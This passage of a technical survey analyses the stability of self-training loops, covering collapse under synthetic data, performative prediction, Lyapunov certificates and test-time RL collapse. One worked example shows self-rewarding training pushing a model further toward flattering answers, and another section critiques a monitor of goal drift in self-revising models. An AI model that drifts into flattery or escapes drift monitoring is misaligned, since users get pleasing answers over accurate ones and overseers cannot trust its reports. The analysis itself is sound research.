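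Every model that trained only on its own output got steadily worse. EDM, one of the diffusion models, remained stable on CIFAR-10 for every λ from 0 to 1, but on FFHQ-64 only for λ below about 0.5.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so it does not predict that anything goes wrong above the threshold, and on CIFAR-10 nothing did. Bertrand and colleagues did not estimate L, ε or α for these models, so the threshold for either dataset is unknown. The FFHQ-64 result therefore does not confirm the 1/2 in the theorem, but the experiments do support the broader claim that keeping enough real data in the mixture prevents collapse.

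The runs provide almost no information about δ because each began from a well-trained model, as near to θ* as the researchers could get. To estimate the size of the basin, someone would have to damage the starting model by increasing amounts until retraining no longer repaired it.

### When models train on one another

The synthetic data in a training set may also come from other companies' models. Wei and colleagues model this as a network, where the weight wᵢⱼ is the share of model i's synthetic data that comes from model j. The state contains the parameters of all the models.

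The equilibrium of such a network may be one that nobody wants. In one of their examples, two models each have a single parameter. The value that best fits the first model's real data is 1, and the value that best fits the second's is −1. When each model is trained with equal weight on its own real data and the other's output, they settle at 1/3 and −1/3. The spectral radius is 0.5, so this equilibrium is attracting, and after a disturbance the models return to these values, which are only a third as far apart as 1 and −1.

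To test stability without computing the full Jacobian, Wei and colleagues reduce each model to one number, βᵢ. It limits how much of a deviation in the incoming synthetic data survives model i's retraining:

βᵢ = λᵢMᵢ / (αᵢ + λᵢ(αᵢ − Lᵢεᵢ)).

Here Mᵢ measures how strongly a change in a source model's parameters alters the training signal that model i receives, and εᵢ is the largest distance between model i's real data and the output of any model that feeds it. The other symbols are defined as before, for model i. The comparison matrix D has entries βᵢwᵢⱼ. Wei and colleagues prove that ρ(J) ≤ ρ(D) when every αᵢ exceeds Lᵢεᵢ, so the equilibrium is attracting if ρ(D) is also below one.

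The two labs in the first section fit this scheme: all four entries of D are 0.6, and ρ(D) is 1.2.

Wei and colleagues also look at the feedback loops inside a network. The gain of a cycle is the geometric mean of the entries of D along it. ρ(D) is at least as large as the largest cycle gain, so a single cycle with a gain of one or more makes the stability test fail. Wei and colleagues infer that the strongest cycle mainly governs ρ(D), but this can mislead. With the two labs, each self-loop has a gain of 0.6, and so does the cycle that runs through both. Every gain is below one, but the deviation still grows by 20% a round because the cycles share members and their effects add up.

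A test by Wei and colleagues shows the same thing. They used four artificial models with a known update map and put half of the training weight on synthetic data. The last two columns give the share of synthetic data at which each criterion reaches its limit.

| Network | ρ(J), exact | ρ(D), upper bound | Largest cycle gain | Limit by ρ(D) | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated models | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
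| Weak ring | 0.606 | 0.700 | 0.450 | 0.714 | 0.825 |
| Strong ring | 0.582 | 0.674 | 0.604 | 0.742 | 0.860 |
| Dense network | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.225 | 0.556 | 0.833 |

In the dense network, no cycle has a gain above 0.225, but ρ(D) is 0.9. The exact value is 0.6, so a developer who relied on D would stop at 56% synthetic data even though the network could tolerate 83%.

Wei and colleagues started each network about 0.001 from its equilibrium, ran it for 250 rounds and found that the deviations shrank at a rate matching ρ(J) to three decimal places. This confirms the rate but gives no information about the basin, because the update map in this test is linear apart from a constant, and under such a map a network returns from any distance if the spectral radius is below one.

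They also ran four real image generators on CIFAR-10, each producing 10,000 images a round. In all four networks, output quality fell as the share of synthetic data rose. Networks with the same overall interaction strength, measured by the norm of the weight matrix, behaved differently. So did networks with the same connections but different weights. Both findings fit a criterion that depends on strengths and connections together. Short cycles had a less clear effect. They seemed to reduce the damage on CIFAR-10, but sometimes sped it up in experiments with simple artificial data.

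The theorem limits only the spectral radius of J, so faults can still grow temporarily. A network can meet its condition even if a small fault in one model produces one ten times larger in another, as long as little of it feeds back to the first. Wei and colleagues also give a stricter test, which requires the largest βᵢ times the norm of the weight matrix to be below one. This also keeps the norm of J below one, which rules out temporary growth near the equilibrium.

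Wei and colleagues deliberately assume that an equilibrium exists and study only its surroundings, leaving global existence and uniqueness to future work. Even proving that a network has an equilibrium would typically require showing that retraining is a continuous map from some closed and bounded set of parameters into itself, which is hard for large models that affect one another. Their proof follows the steps of the linearization theorem above, including the ball of unknown radius, which they shrink further "if needed". *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves convergence in some cases where contraction arguments do not apply, for loops in which people with differing preferences select the output.

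### The Variance Inequality

*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) uses the word "stability" for a weaker property, namely that the next update will, on average, raise the system's score on an external set of tests. The paper splits a self-improvement loop into a generator that produces outputs, a verifier that scores them and an updater that changes the parameters.

Let c measure how well the update lines up with the direction that would raise the score fastest. Let g and v be the noise from generation and from verification, as variances relative to the squared slope of the score. Let η be the step size and B a limit on the curvature of the score. Chojecki's Variance Inequality is

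c > (ηB/2)(c² + g + v).

If the condition holds, the expected score rises. With c = 0.5, ηB = 0.1 and g = v = 4, the right-hand side is about 0.41 and the condition holds. If v rises to 6, the right-hand side becomes 0.51 and the condition fails. Chojecki recommends improving the verifier, since people can often make checking more reliable with unit tests, proof checkers or several independent judges.

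He uses the inequality to explain why models often fail to improve by checking their own work. If the same model generates and verifies without outside information, both kinds of noise are about equally large, and he argues that realistic step sizes then rarely satisfy the inequality. He calls this the Hallucination Barrier. But another of his corollaries shows that for any fixed noise level and any positive c, a small enough step satisfies the inequality, so the barrier is a limit on step size. His argument also sets c close to one for a model that checks itself. That seems too high, because a verifier with the same blind spots as the generator will often accept its mistakes.

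The Variance Inequality is even more local than the linearization theorem. It concerns a single step from the current parameters, and its proof relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small steps. It does not involve an equilibrium, so it cannot show that the loop converges to one, or from how far away. The proof also treats systematic bias in the updates as negligible, although a steady push in one direction can carry a loop out of its basin.

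If there is any noise, the inequality must also fail at the best possible parameters. The slope of the score is zero there, so following it gains nothing, while random errors can still lower the score. A loop that climbs towards a maximum will therefore reach a point where the inequality no longer guarantees progress. Whether it then stays nearby depends on the basin.

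## Getting a stated distance from contraction bounds

A limit on how fast the Jacobian J changes away from an equilibrium gives a value for the distance δ, which the linearization theorem leaves unspecified. Cătinaş remarked in *Estimating the radius of an attraction ball* (2009) that no estimate of the ball's size was known, and derived one from such a limit and the norm of J.

### Two safe radii

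Let κ be the norm of J at the equilibrium e, and suppose it is below one. Suppose also that at every state within some distance R of e, the Jacobian differs from J by at most M times that state's distance from e. At distance s, the Jacobian's norm is then at most κ + Ms, which stays below one while s is below

(1 − κ)/M.

Inside a ball of this radius, G shortens every small step, so it brings any two states closer together. G leaves e, which is in the ball, fixed, so every starting state in the ball returns to e.

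To prove the return alone, one can follow the straight line from e to the start. Along it the Jacobian's norm is at most κ at one end and κ + Ms at the other, so its average is at most κ + Ms/2. One round therefore leaves the loop at most (κ + Ms/2)s from e, and the distance keeps falling if s starts below

2(1 − κ)/M.

This radius is twice as large because it allows two starting points to move apart while both approach e. Cătinaş likewise does not require G to contract throughout his ball, and he notes that his estimate can be exact. For x → 0.5x + x², κ is 0.5 and M is 2, so the second formula gives a radius of 0.5, which is itself an equilibrium.

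Both formulas hold only if the resulting ball lies within R. In the example map x → 0.5x + x³, the derivative is 0.5 + 3x², so M is 3R. With R = 0.1, M is 0.3 and the second formula gives 3.3, almost five times the true radius of 0.707. But that M applies only within 0.1 of zero, so the proof covers only a radius of 0.1. A larger R raises M and lowers the formula's result, and the best R is the one that equals the result. This gives 0.408 for the first formula, which is where the derivative reaches one, and 0.577 for the second. Between these values, as described above, two starting points can move apart while both approach zero. For example, 0.55 and 0.56 go to 0.441 and 0.456.

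A certified radius of 0.408 is 58% of the true one, so if the worst direction is what matters, the loss in distance is only 42%. In 100 dimensions, though, a ball with 58% of the radius has only about 10⁻²⁴ of the volume. A start chosen at random from the larger ball would almost never fall inside the certified one, even though it would return. With a certified radius of 0.577, the share of the volume is about 10⁻⁹.

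Because κ is a norm, the formulas also fail for an equilibrium where deviations grow before they shrink, unless one changes the measure of distance. The two-variable loop from the previous section,

u → 0.5u + u³ + 10v, v → 0.5v,

has a norm of about 10 at zero. If one counts each unit of v as 20 units of distance, the norm falls to 0.81 and the second formula gives a radius of 0.357 in the new measure. In ordinary distance this guarantees a return from anywhere within 0.018 of zero. The loop fails from v = 0.05, so the guarantee is within a factor of three of the truth.

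With a known radius, we can also calculate how much error the loop can absorb, something the finite-sample theorem for retraining did not provide. If each round multiplies the distance by at most α and adds an error of at most η, the loop ends up within η/(1 − α) of the equilibrium, as *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) proves for several models retraining on data they influence. This bound must be no more than the radius. Within 0.408 of zero, the example map multiplies the distance by at most 0.667, so errors of up to 0.136 per round cannot push the loop out of that range. This limit is tight, because a steady push larger than 0.136 carries away even a loop that starts at the equilibrium, as the earlier discussion of new errors showed.

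### A certified radius for agents that learn together

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, give a radius of this kind for a learning process in which several agents play a game repeatedly. Each agent adjusts its policy parameters in the direction that raises its own expected reward. The equilibria are Nash equilibria, where no agent gains by changing only its own policy. A game can have several, some much better for everyone than others.

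Their condition on an equilibrium is that the update points back towards it with a strength of at least μ times the distance. They call such an equilibrium "SOS", for second-order stationary, which has nothing to do with sums of squares. If L limits how fast the Jacobian of the update direction changes, the certified radius is

μ/(2L).

At distance r, the linear part of the update pulls inwards with strength at least μr, and the error of the linear approximation is at most Lr²/2. At the certified radius, that error is a quarter of the pull. The pull exceeds the error up to 2μ/L, so the same argument would support a radius four times as large if L still holds out to that distance.

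They then add a correction that takes account of how each agent's behaviour will change what the others learn. Let λ be the strength of the correction and μ_M the extra inward pull it provides. The radius becomes

(μ + λμ_M)/(2L).

With μ = 0.2, L = 1, λ = 1 and μ_M = 0.1, the radius would grow from 0.1 to 0.15. This assumes that L is the same with and without the correction. The correction has its own curvature, and if that raised L from 1 to 2, the radius would shrink to 0.075. The correction also moves the equilibrium by an amount roughly proportional to λ, so the larger ball has a different centre and may leave out some starts that the old one covered. To return to the original equilibrium, Shcherbinin and colleagues fade the correction out once the agents have entered the basin. Their proof that this works assumes that the agents then stay in the certified ball, but the agents learn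 from random samples, and sampling noise could push them out of the ball.

In Stag Hunt, a two-player game in which cooperating has the highest reward but is risky, the correction raised the share of starting points that led to cooperation from 27.0% to 42.6%, measured on a grid of 441. Shcherbinin and colleagues did not measure μ_M, so the experiment supports the idea of a wider basin but does not test the formula. There is almost no evidence with neural policies. The methods differed in only one environment, a cooking game called Overcooked, where the median score was zero for every method and a single run produced most of the apparent advantage.

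### Contraction everywhere

If the derivative bound holds at every state, the ball can grow to include the whole space. Banach's fixed-point theorem covers this case. Suppose G maps a complete space (one with no missing limit points) into itself, and for some c below one brings every pair of states closer by at least that factor:

distance(G(x), G(y)) ≤ c · distance(x, y).

Then G has exactly one equilibrium, and the loop converges to it from every starting point. After t rounds, the distance to the equilibrium is at most cᵗ times the original distance. The theorem also implies that if the first round moves the state by s, the equilibrium is at most s/(1 − c) from the starting point. With c = 0.8 and a first step of 0.1, that distance is at most 0.5.

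A loop that contracts everywhere cannot have both a good and a bad equilibrium, because the distance between the two would have to shrink while neither moves. Every starting version therefore ends up at the same equilibrium, whether good or bad, so careful preparation of the first version makes no lasting difference.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

The best-developed application is performative prediction, introduced by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains on the outcomes it helped to cause. In each round, the new parameters θ are those with the lowest expected loss on the data that the previous model produced. Three constants determine whether this converges:

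- ε limits how strongly the model affects the data. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd in Wasserstein distance.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the least upward curvature of the loss in any direction of parameter space. A loss with γ above zero is called strongly convex.

If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the expected loss by at most βεd. Since that slope rises at a rate of at least γ, the lowest point moves by at most εβd/γ. Retraining is therefore a contraction with factor εβ/γ whenever that ratio is below one, and by Banach's theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues proved the contraction for any ε, β and γ that satisfy these conditions.

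"Performative Prediction" illustrates the outcome with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. For one choice of constants, retraining follows θ → 0.2 + 0.2θ, which converges to 0.25 from any start. The model at 0.25 is the best response to the data it has already shaped, but the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces has θ = 1/3. So even though retraining reaches this equilibrium from every start, it is not the best one available.

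Each assumption matters. If the loss is linear in θ, it has no curvature, and Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever from any start except zero, however small ε is. A cutoff in how people use predictions can make ε infinite. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of schools that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Near the threshold, a tiny change in a prediction decides whether a student gets help, so the chance of graduating jumps. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the restrictions on the model's influence "patently false in practice". Once the ratio is clearly above one, finding even one stable model is in general at least as hard as finding a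 Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game.

They solve this by choosing at random among several models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produces, and suitable learning algorithms always find a stable mixture, whatever effect predictions have. For example, if the outcome is 1 for θ up to 0.5 and 0 above it, no single model is stable, but an equal mix of models just below and just above 0.5 is very nearly stable. However, this approach gives up the property at issue here, because the loop need not return to anything.

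Neural networks fail the convexity condition for every positive γ. A strongly convex loss has only one lowest point, but reordering the best network's internal units gives equally good networks with different parameters.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this by measuring distance between predictions instead of parameters. All those copies then count as one state, and a loss such as squared error curves upwards in the prediction. The contraction factor is √(Cε) · B/γ, where B is the steepest slope of the loss, γ is now its curvature in the prediction, and C limits how much rarer any kind of input can become under a deployed model. ε now uses a stricter comparison of data distributions, which requires that no model make possible an outcome that another rules out. For squared error with ten classes, B is √10 and γ is 1, so contraction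 requires Cε below 0.1.

The full result also requires the set of prediction functions to be convex, meaning that the average of any two networks' predictions must also be the prediction of some network in the set. Networks of a fixed size do not generally satisfy this, and the theorem then guarantees only convergence to a small neighbourhood. It also assumes that every retraining run finds the best network for its data. The contraction is therefore proved for an idealised learner, and for real networks it depends on how close training comes to that ideal.

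### When a model rewards itself

In self-rewarding training, a model scores its own answers and learns from the scores. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a contraction that overcomes a poor start. The reward in its analysis is the logarithm of the probability the model already assigns to an answer. The "policy condition number" is the quantity that contracts, and it is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is 0.1 on every prompt, the number is 10, and it falls to 1 when the model is certain.

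The condition number measures confidence, and a model can be confident in bad answers. Solving Fu and colleagues' training objective exactly means that each round raises every answer's probability to some power above one, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the power is two and the only possible answers are a flattering one and a blunt one. A model that flatters with probability 0.6 goes to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96, while one that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.31, 0.16 and 0.04. The condition number is the same for both models in every round and approaches one, even though their behaviour moves in opposite directions. In the space of policies this is the reverse of a contraction, with a boundary at 0.5 between two basins. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not optimize for any external preference. They also describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model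 amplifying its own biases, but in this example the process amplifies them.

They do prove a bound on how often the final model lacks confidence, assuming that the model class contains the ideal result of each update. But the bound says less about recovery than it appears to. It is proportional to

1/√m + √K₀/(1 + √(nm))^((T−1)/2),

where K₀ is the initial condition number, n the number of samples per round and T the number of rounds. The remaining symbol, m, is the lowest probability that any version, including the first, gives its favourite answer on any prompt. By that definition K₀ can never exceed 1/m, so the sum is at most 2/√m after one round and never falls below 1/√m. All the later rounds together can improve the bound by no more than a factor of two. An unconfident first version also makes m small, so the starting point never really drops out.

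### Goals that change less and less

*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) applies contraction to a system's goals. Alongside its ordinary goals, a self-modifying system would pursue a metagoal of keeping each change to those goals at most c times the size of the last, where c is below one. If the first change has size 0.1 and c is 0.9, the changes add up to at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. A system that kept to this rule would settle on some set of goals, and one could state in advance how far its goals might move.

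The rule compares a system with its own past, however, whereas Banach's theorem compares two different starts. Let g be a goal, represented as a number, and let h be the next change to it:

(g, h) → (g + h, 0.9h).

Two systems that start at g = 0 and g = 5 with the same h both obey the metagoal, and they stay 5 apart forever. A system with bad goals would settle near them, and replacing them with good ones might violate the metagoal because the change would be too large.

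Goertzel argues that the whole system would still contract on average, because the metagoal keeps reducing differences. He calls his proofs rough sketches and lists ways the argument could fail. The system might give the metagoal too little effort, rare events might outweigh the average, the measure of distance might miss changes that matter, or self-modification might weaken the metagoal. He has neither proved nor measured the contraction, and the two-system example shows that the metagoal alone does not guarantee it.

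### A drift limit that depends on an assumption

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, monitor a language model that revises its own answers for up to 20 cycles. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical distribution, all relative to the first version. They approximate the expected drift D by

D → LD + Lμ,

where μ is the average gain in quality per cycle and L is supposed to relate changes in quality to drift. If L is below one, D converges to Lμ/(1 − L). With L = 0.8 and μ = 0.1, it goes from zero to 0.08, 0.144 and 0.195, and eventually to 0.08/0.2 = 0.4. With L = 0.9, the limit is 0.9.

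The contraction comes entirely from multiplying the old drift by L, a step that Sahoo and colleagues assume. Another of their propositions limits only the change in drift, to at most L times the change in quality. It doesn't make old drift fade, so drift could grow by 0.08 every cycle, reaching 0.4 after five cycles and 0.8 after ten, with no limit below the index's maximum.

Their measurements do not supply the missing support. Across 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, the average index was 0.335, below the alarm threshold of 0.44, and it levelled off within three to five cycles. But a run stopped if it crossed the threshold, which helped keep the recorded values low. The recurrence also fits these runs poorly. Quality rose by 0.088 on average, and runs took about nine cycles to converge, so μ was roughly 0.01. For drift to level off at 0.335, L would have to be about 0.97,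 and drift would then take more than 20 cycles to get halfway there.

The index measures distance from the first version, which may be flawed. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors could miss such a flaw. The index would count repairing it as drift and would give a score of zero to a system that returned to its starting behaviour.

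## Lyapunov functions, and two self-training loops with known basins

The contraction bounds are smaller than the example map's true radius because they assume that the Jacobian changes as fast as its limit allows at every distance from the equilibrium. Aleksandr Lyapunov developed a less demanding test in the 1890s. One chooses a function V that is zero at the equilibrium e and positive everywhere else, then checks that V falls in every round. V can be the distance to e or any other measure that suits the loop.

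### A number that falls every round

Let Ω be a sublevel set of V, the set of all states where V is at most some constant c. Suppose that G and V are continuous, that Ω is bounded, and that

V(G(x)) < V(x)

for every state x in Ω except e. Then every start in Ω returns to e, so Ω is a certified region.

A loop that starts in Ω never leaves, since V starts at or below c and only falls. V therefore approaches some limit L, which is at least zero. If L were positive, the states in Ω where V is at least L would form a closed, bounded set that does not contain e, so the drop in V would have a smallest value m > 0 on that set. V would then fall by at least m in every round and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So L is zero, and because V is zero only at e, the loop converges to e.

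Ω has to be bounded because some functions V also shrink far from e, and such a V could keep falling while the system goes to infinity. Most of the literature treats continuous time, so *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the theorem and related results for repeated maps.

For the example map, V = x² is enough. One round turns x² into x²(0.5 + x²)², which is smaller than x² exactly when x² is below 0.5. Every sublevel set with c below 0.5 is therefore a certified region, and together they cover the whole basin. The theorem also guarantees that the loop stays inside the sublevel set it started in as it returns.

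Repeating a map can move the state in jumps, so a basin may consist of separate pieces, as *Methods for determination and approximation of domains of attraction* points out. Under x → x(0.5 + x² − 0.1x⁴), for example, a start at about 3.237 lands on zero in one round, even though another equilibrium lies in between, at about 3.078. A sublevel set that grows outwards from e will usually miss such pieces. This does not affect the radius r, which depends only on the nearest start that fails to return.

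### When V sometimes stays level

Suppose two models take turns. Each new version of the first takes over the second's deviation v in full, and each new version of the second takes over half of the first's deviation u:

(u, v) → (v, 0.5u).

With V = u² + v², a loop that starts at (0, 1) moves to (1, 0), where V is still 1. V falls to 0.25 in the next round. Lyapunov's condition fails because V does not fall in the first round, but LaSalle's theorem still applies. It requires a closed, bounded set that the loop never leaves and on which V never rises. The loop then approaches the largest set of states in which it could run forever without changing V. Here, V stays the same only when u is zero, and from any such state except (0, 0), the next state has a nonzero u. The loop therefore returns to (0, 0) from every starting point.

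LaSalle's theorem is also useful when there is a line of equilibria. In the loop where testing halves the visible faults u and leaves the hidden faults h unchanged, u² + h² never rises, and it stays constant wherever u is zero. The theorem implies that u tends to zero, but it does not determine which of the equilibria at u = 0 the loop approaches.

### Where V comes from

Squared distance does not work for the loop with temporary growth,

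u → 0.5u + u³ + 10v, v → 0.5v,

because a small v makes the distance grow about tenfold in the first round. Bof and colleagues describe the standard way to get a better V from the Jacobian J at the equilibrium. One solves

JᵀPJ − P = −I

for the matrix P, where I is the identity matrix, and sets V(x) = xᵀPx. If the update were exactly linear, this V would fall by u² + v² in each round. For the loop above, the solution is approximately

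V = 1.33u² + 17.8uv + 298v².

V weights a unit of v about 15 times as heavily as a unit of u, close to the factor of 20 chosen by hand in the previous section. The cubic term makes V rise far from zero, but V still falls wherever it is below 2/3, a region that contains every start within 0.047 of zero. The loop fails from 0.05, so this guarantee is nearly exact. The contraction bound gave only 0.018. No larger sublevel set of this V can work, because V is 2/3 at another equilibrium, u = 0.707, v = 0.

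The converse theorems show that a suitable V exists under mild conditions. The version that Bof and colleagues prove requires small deviations to eventually shrink at a geometric rate. V can then be the sum of the squared deviations over N rounds, starting with the current one. One round later, the sum loses its oldest term and gains a new one. If N is large enough that every deviation is smaller after N rounds than at the start, the new term is smaller than the one it replaces, so V falls. For the linear part of the loop above, N = 8 is enough.

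*Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (2015) includes a converse theorem for loops in which a state can have several possible successors. In such a loop, the equilibrium is stable, and stays stable under small disturbances, if and only if a smooth Lyapunov function exists.

These theorems do not make V easy to find. Calculating the sum for a state requires running the loop from that state, but a proof about a region would need a formula that covers every state in it.

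### Why a poor V certifies a small region

*Regions of Attraction Approximation Using Individual Invariance* (2018) describes two tasks, finding a suitable V and then enlarging the region it certifies. A poor choice of V can fail at either. Squared distance fails at the first task for the loop with temporary growth, where it certifies no region.

Even a V that falls everywhere in the basin can certify too small a radius if its sublevel sets have the wrong shape. For the example map, let V be x² when x is positive and 100x² when x is negative. The loop never changes the sign of x, so this V falls from every start in the basin except zero. The largest usable sublevel set is V < 0.5, because any larger one would include the equilibrium at 0.707. On the negative side, that set extends only to −0.071, so the certified radius is a tenth of the true one.

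People often fix the form of V in advance, such as a quadratic, and adjust only its coefficients. Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, note that the resulting regions, if any, are generally conservative, meaning smaller than the true basin. They also describe a way to enlarge a known region by repeatedly adding every state that the map sends into it. For the example map, contraction certifies a radius of 0.408. Three enlargement steps increase it to 0.526, 0.606 and then 0.654, and further steps converge to the full basin. In many dimensions, however, each step makes the region more complicated to describe, so the method soon becomes impractical for formal proofs. People also use automated searches over polynomials or neural networks to look for a better-shaped V from the start.

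### Functions that describe the whole basin

Let the sum in the converse theorem run forever:

V(x) = |x(0)|² + |x(1)|² + |x(2)|² + ...

Serry and colleagues prove that, if small deviations from the equilibrium shrink geometrically, a sum of this kind is finite for starting points inside the basin and for no others. If the sum is finite, its terms must approach zero, so the loop converges to the equilibrium. Conversely, once a returning loop gets close to the equilibrium, its deviations shrink geometrically, so the rest of the sum is finite. For the example map, V is about 0.013 at x = 0.1, 2.8 at 0.7 and 5.8 at 0.707. It is infinite at the edge of the basin and beyond.

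A function of this kind is a maximal Lyapunov function. Vannelli and Vidyasagar introduced them for continuous time, where the basin is exactly the region on which V is finite. Vladimir Zubov had earlier used a function W that stays between zero and one. One way to relate the two is W = 1 − exp(−V), so the basin is the set where W is below one.

*Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) works out a case that closely resembles the example map. In continuous time, x changes at the rate −x + x³, so the basin of zero runs from −1 to 1. The maximal Lyapunov function is V = −½ ln(1 − x²), which goes to infinity at both edges of the basin. Rescaling it as W = 1 − exp(−2V) gives W = x².

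According to *Estimating the Region of Attraction Using Polynomial Optimization* (2017), the sublevel sets of a maximal Lyapunov function approximate the basin as closely as one likes. But few loops have a formula for this function, and *Methods for determination and approximation of the domain of attraction* argues that using Zubov's theorem to find the basin already requires knowing the basin. In practice, one approximates V or W and must then prove that the approximation decreases as the loop runs.

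Serry and colleagues also adapt the sum to exclude unsafe paths, by multiplying each term by a weight that is infinite outside a chosen safe set. V is then finite only if the loop converges without ever leaving that set. In the loop with temporary growth, suppose that any value of u above 0.3 is unsafe. A start at u = 0 and v = 0.04 returns to zero, but u reaches 0.4 after one round, so the start is in the basin but not in the safe basin.

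### Training a model to agree with itself

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on problems without an answer key. The model answers each problem several times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate where this loop ends up for a single problem with n possible answers.

The state is the list of probabilities p₁, ..., pₙ that the model gives to the answers. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it. Training also includes exploration, a pull of strength c towards giving every answer the same probability. For each answer i, the two together produce

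pᵢ(pᵢ − S₂) + c(1/n − pᵢ),

where S₂ is the sum of the squared probabilities, or the chance that two samples agree. The first term favours answers that are already popular, and the second spreads the probability out again.

Under ordinary policy gradient, this expression is the rate of change of the answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Under a variant called natural policy gradient, it is the rate of change of pᵢ itself. Both idealise training by assuming exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Following either one for a fixed time gives an update map G with the same equilibria and basins.

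Hwang and Hwang find a function that never falls as training proceeds. For this form of exploration it is

F_c = S₃/3 − S₂²/4 − (c/2)(S₂ − 1/n),

where S₃ is the sum of the cubed probabilities. One can think of F_c as a landscape on which training always climbs. Since −F_c never rises, LaSalle's theorem applies, and the loop approaches states where F_c stops changing.

To show that the loop converges to a single equilibrium, we still have to rule out two possibilities. First, the loop might approach the edge of the state space, where some answer has probability zero. Exploration would then make the sum of the log probabilities grow at a steady rate, but that sum can never exceed −n log n. Second, the loop might drift forever along a connected set of equilibria. Łojasiewicz's inequality, which holds for every polynomial, rules this out. It implies that near an equilibrium the slope of F_c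 cannot be too small compared with the height still to climb, so the remaining path has finite length and ends at one point.

At an equilibrium the expression above is zero for every answer, which means that each probability solves the same quadratic equation and can take only one of two values. This makes it possible to list all the equilibria. For n of at least 3, the strength of exploration determines which of them are stable:

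- If c is below 1/n, only committed states are stable, meaning states in which one answer leads. Almost every start commits to whichever answer was most probable at the beginning.
- If c is between 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)), both the committed states and the uniform state, where all answers are equally likely, are stable. The start determines the outcome.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), every start ends at the uniform state.

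With ten answers, the two boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.278.

Now take ten answers and c = 0.2. Suppose one answer leads with probability M and the other nine are equal. They stay equal, so M alone describes the state. The leader gains ground exactly when

(10/9) · M(1 − M) > c.

At M = 0.2 the left-hand side is 0.178, so the lead shrinks and the model spreads out again. At M = 0.25 it is 0.208, and the lead grows. The two sides are equal at M = 0.235 and M = 0.765. A model that starts with less than about 23.5% on the leader therefore returns to the uniform state, and one that starts above that ends with 76.5% on the leader.

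For natural policy gradient, one can also calculate the radius r of the uniform state's basin over all possible starts, using Lyapunov's method with squared distance as V. Let q be the deviation from the uniform state and ρ its length. Half the squared distance then changes at the rate

−0.1ρ² + Σqᵢ³ − ρ⁴.

For a given ρ, the sum of cubes is largest when one answer leads and the rest are equal, and it is then 0.843ρ³. The whole expression is therefore negative for ρ between 0 and 0.143. A model that starts at the equilibrium with 23.5% on the leader is exactly this far away and does not return, so r is 0.143.

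Other directions are much safer. If the model starts with two answers exactly tied at 25% and the other eight equal, it is 0.237 from the uniform state and still returns to it. If it starts with one answer at 25% and the other nine equal, it is only 0.158 away but commits to that answer.

Stopping a commitment early also takes less exploration. With one leader at 15%, c must exceed 0.142. The threshold rises to 0.233 at 30% and to 0.278 at 50% and above.

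### What happened in real models

Hwang and Hwang tested the boundaries on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that answered 64 ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter each. They trained it with groups of 16 samples, which lowers the predicted upper boundary from 0.278 to 0.243. When they slowly increased c for a model that had already committed, it spread out again at 0.243, or within one evaluation of it, with all four random seeds. When they held c fixed instead, it spread out again below the predicted value.

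Actual test-time reinforcement learning rewards only the most common answer in the group. For that reward, Hwang and Hwang compute boundaries of 0.363 and 0.766 when one answer leads and the rest are equal. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, also divides the rewards in each group by their spread. If exploration is not divided by the same spread, the model should need 2.07 times as much exploration before it is released. The measured factor was between 1.89 and 2.13.

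A harder test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics dataset with free-form answers. Here the exploration term was a bonus for rare answers, equal to a coefficient times the negative logarithm of the answer's share of the group. Near collapse, when the G samples in a group disagree at all, typically G − 1 give the leading answer and one gives another. The leading answer's reward is then higher by 1, and the other answer's bonus is higher by the coefficient times log(G − 1). The difference in bonus should therefore outweigh the difference in reward when the coefficient exceeds 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.514 for groups of 8.

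Without the bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems that weren't nearly unanimous at the start collapsed onto one answer within 200 steps. With a coefficient of 0.6, at most 2% had collapsed by then in any of six seeds. Further runs placed the threshold between 0.45 and 0.6. When the bonus was added after GRPO's division, the predicted threshold was 1.375 and the measured one was between 1.2 and 1.8.

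These are good results for such a simple theory, but they mostly test the values of c at which basins appear and disappear, because the main experiments began with models that were either spread out or already committed. They do not show where the border lies between those two extremes, so the 23.5% figure has been calculated but not measured. When c was between the two boundaries, the outcome also depended on the random seed, the learning rate and the optimizer.

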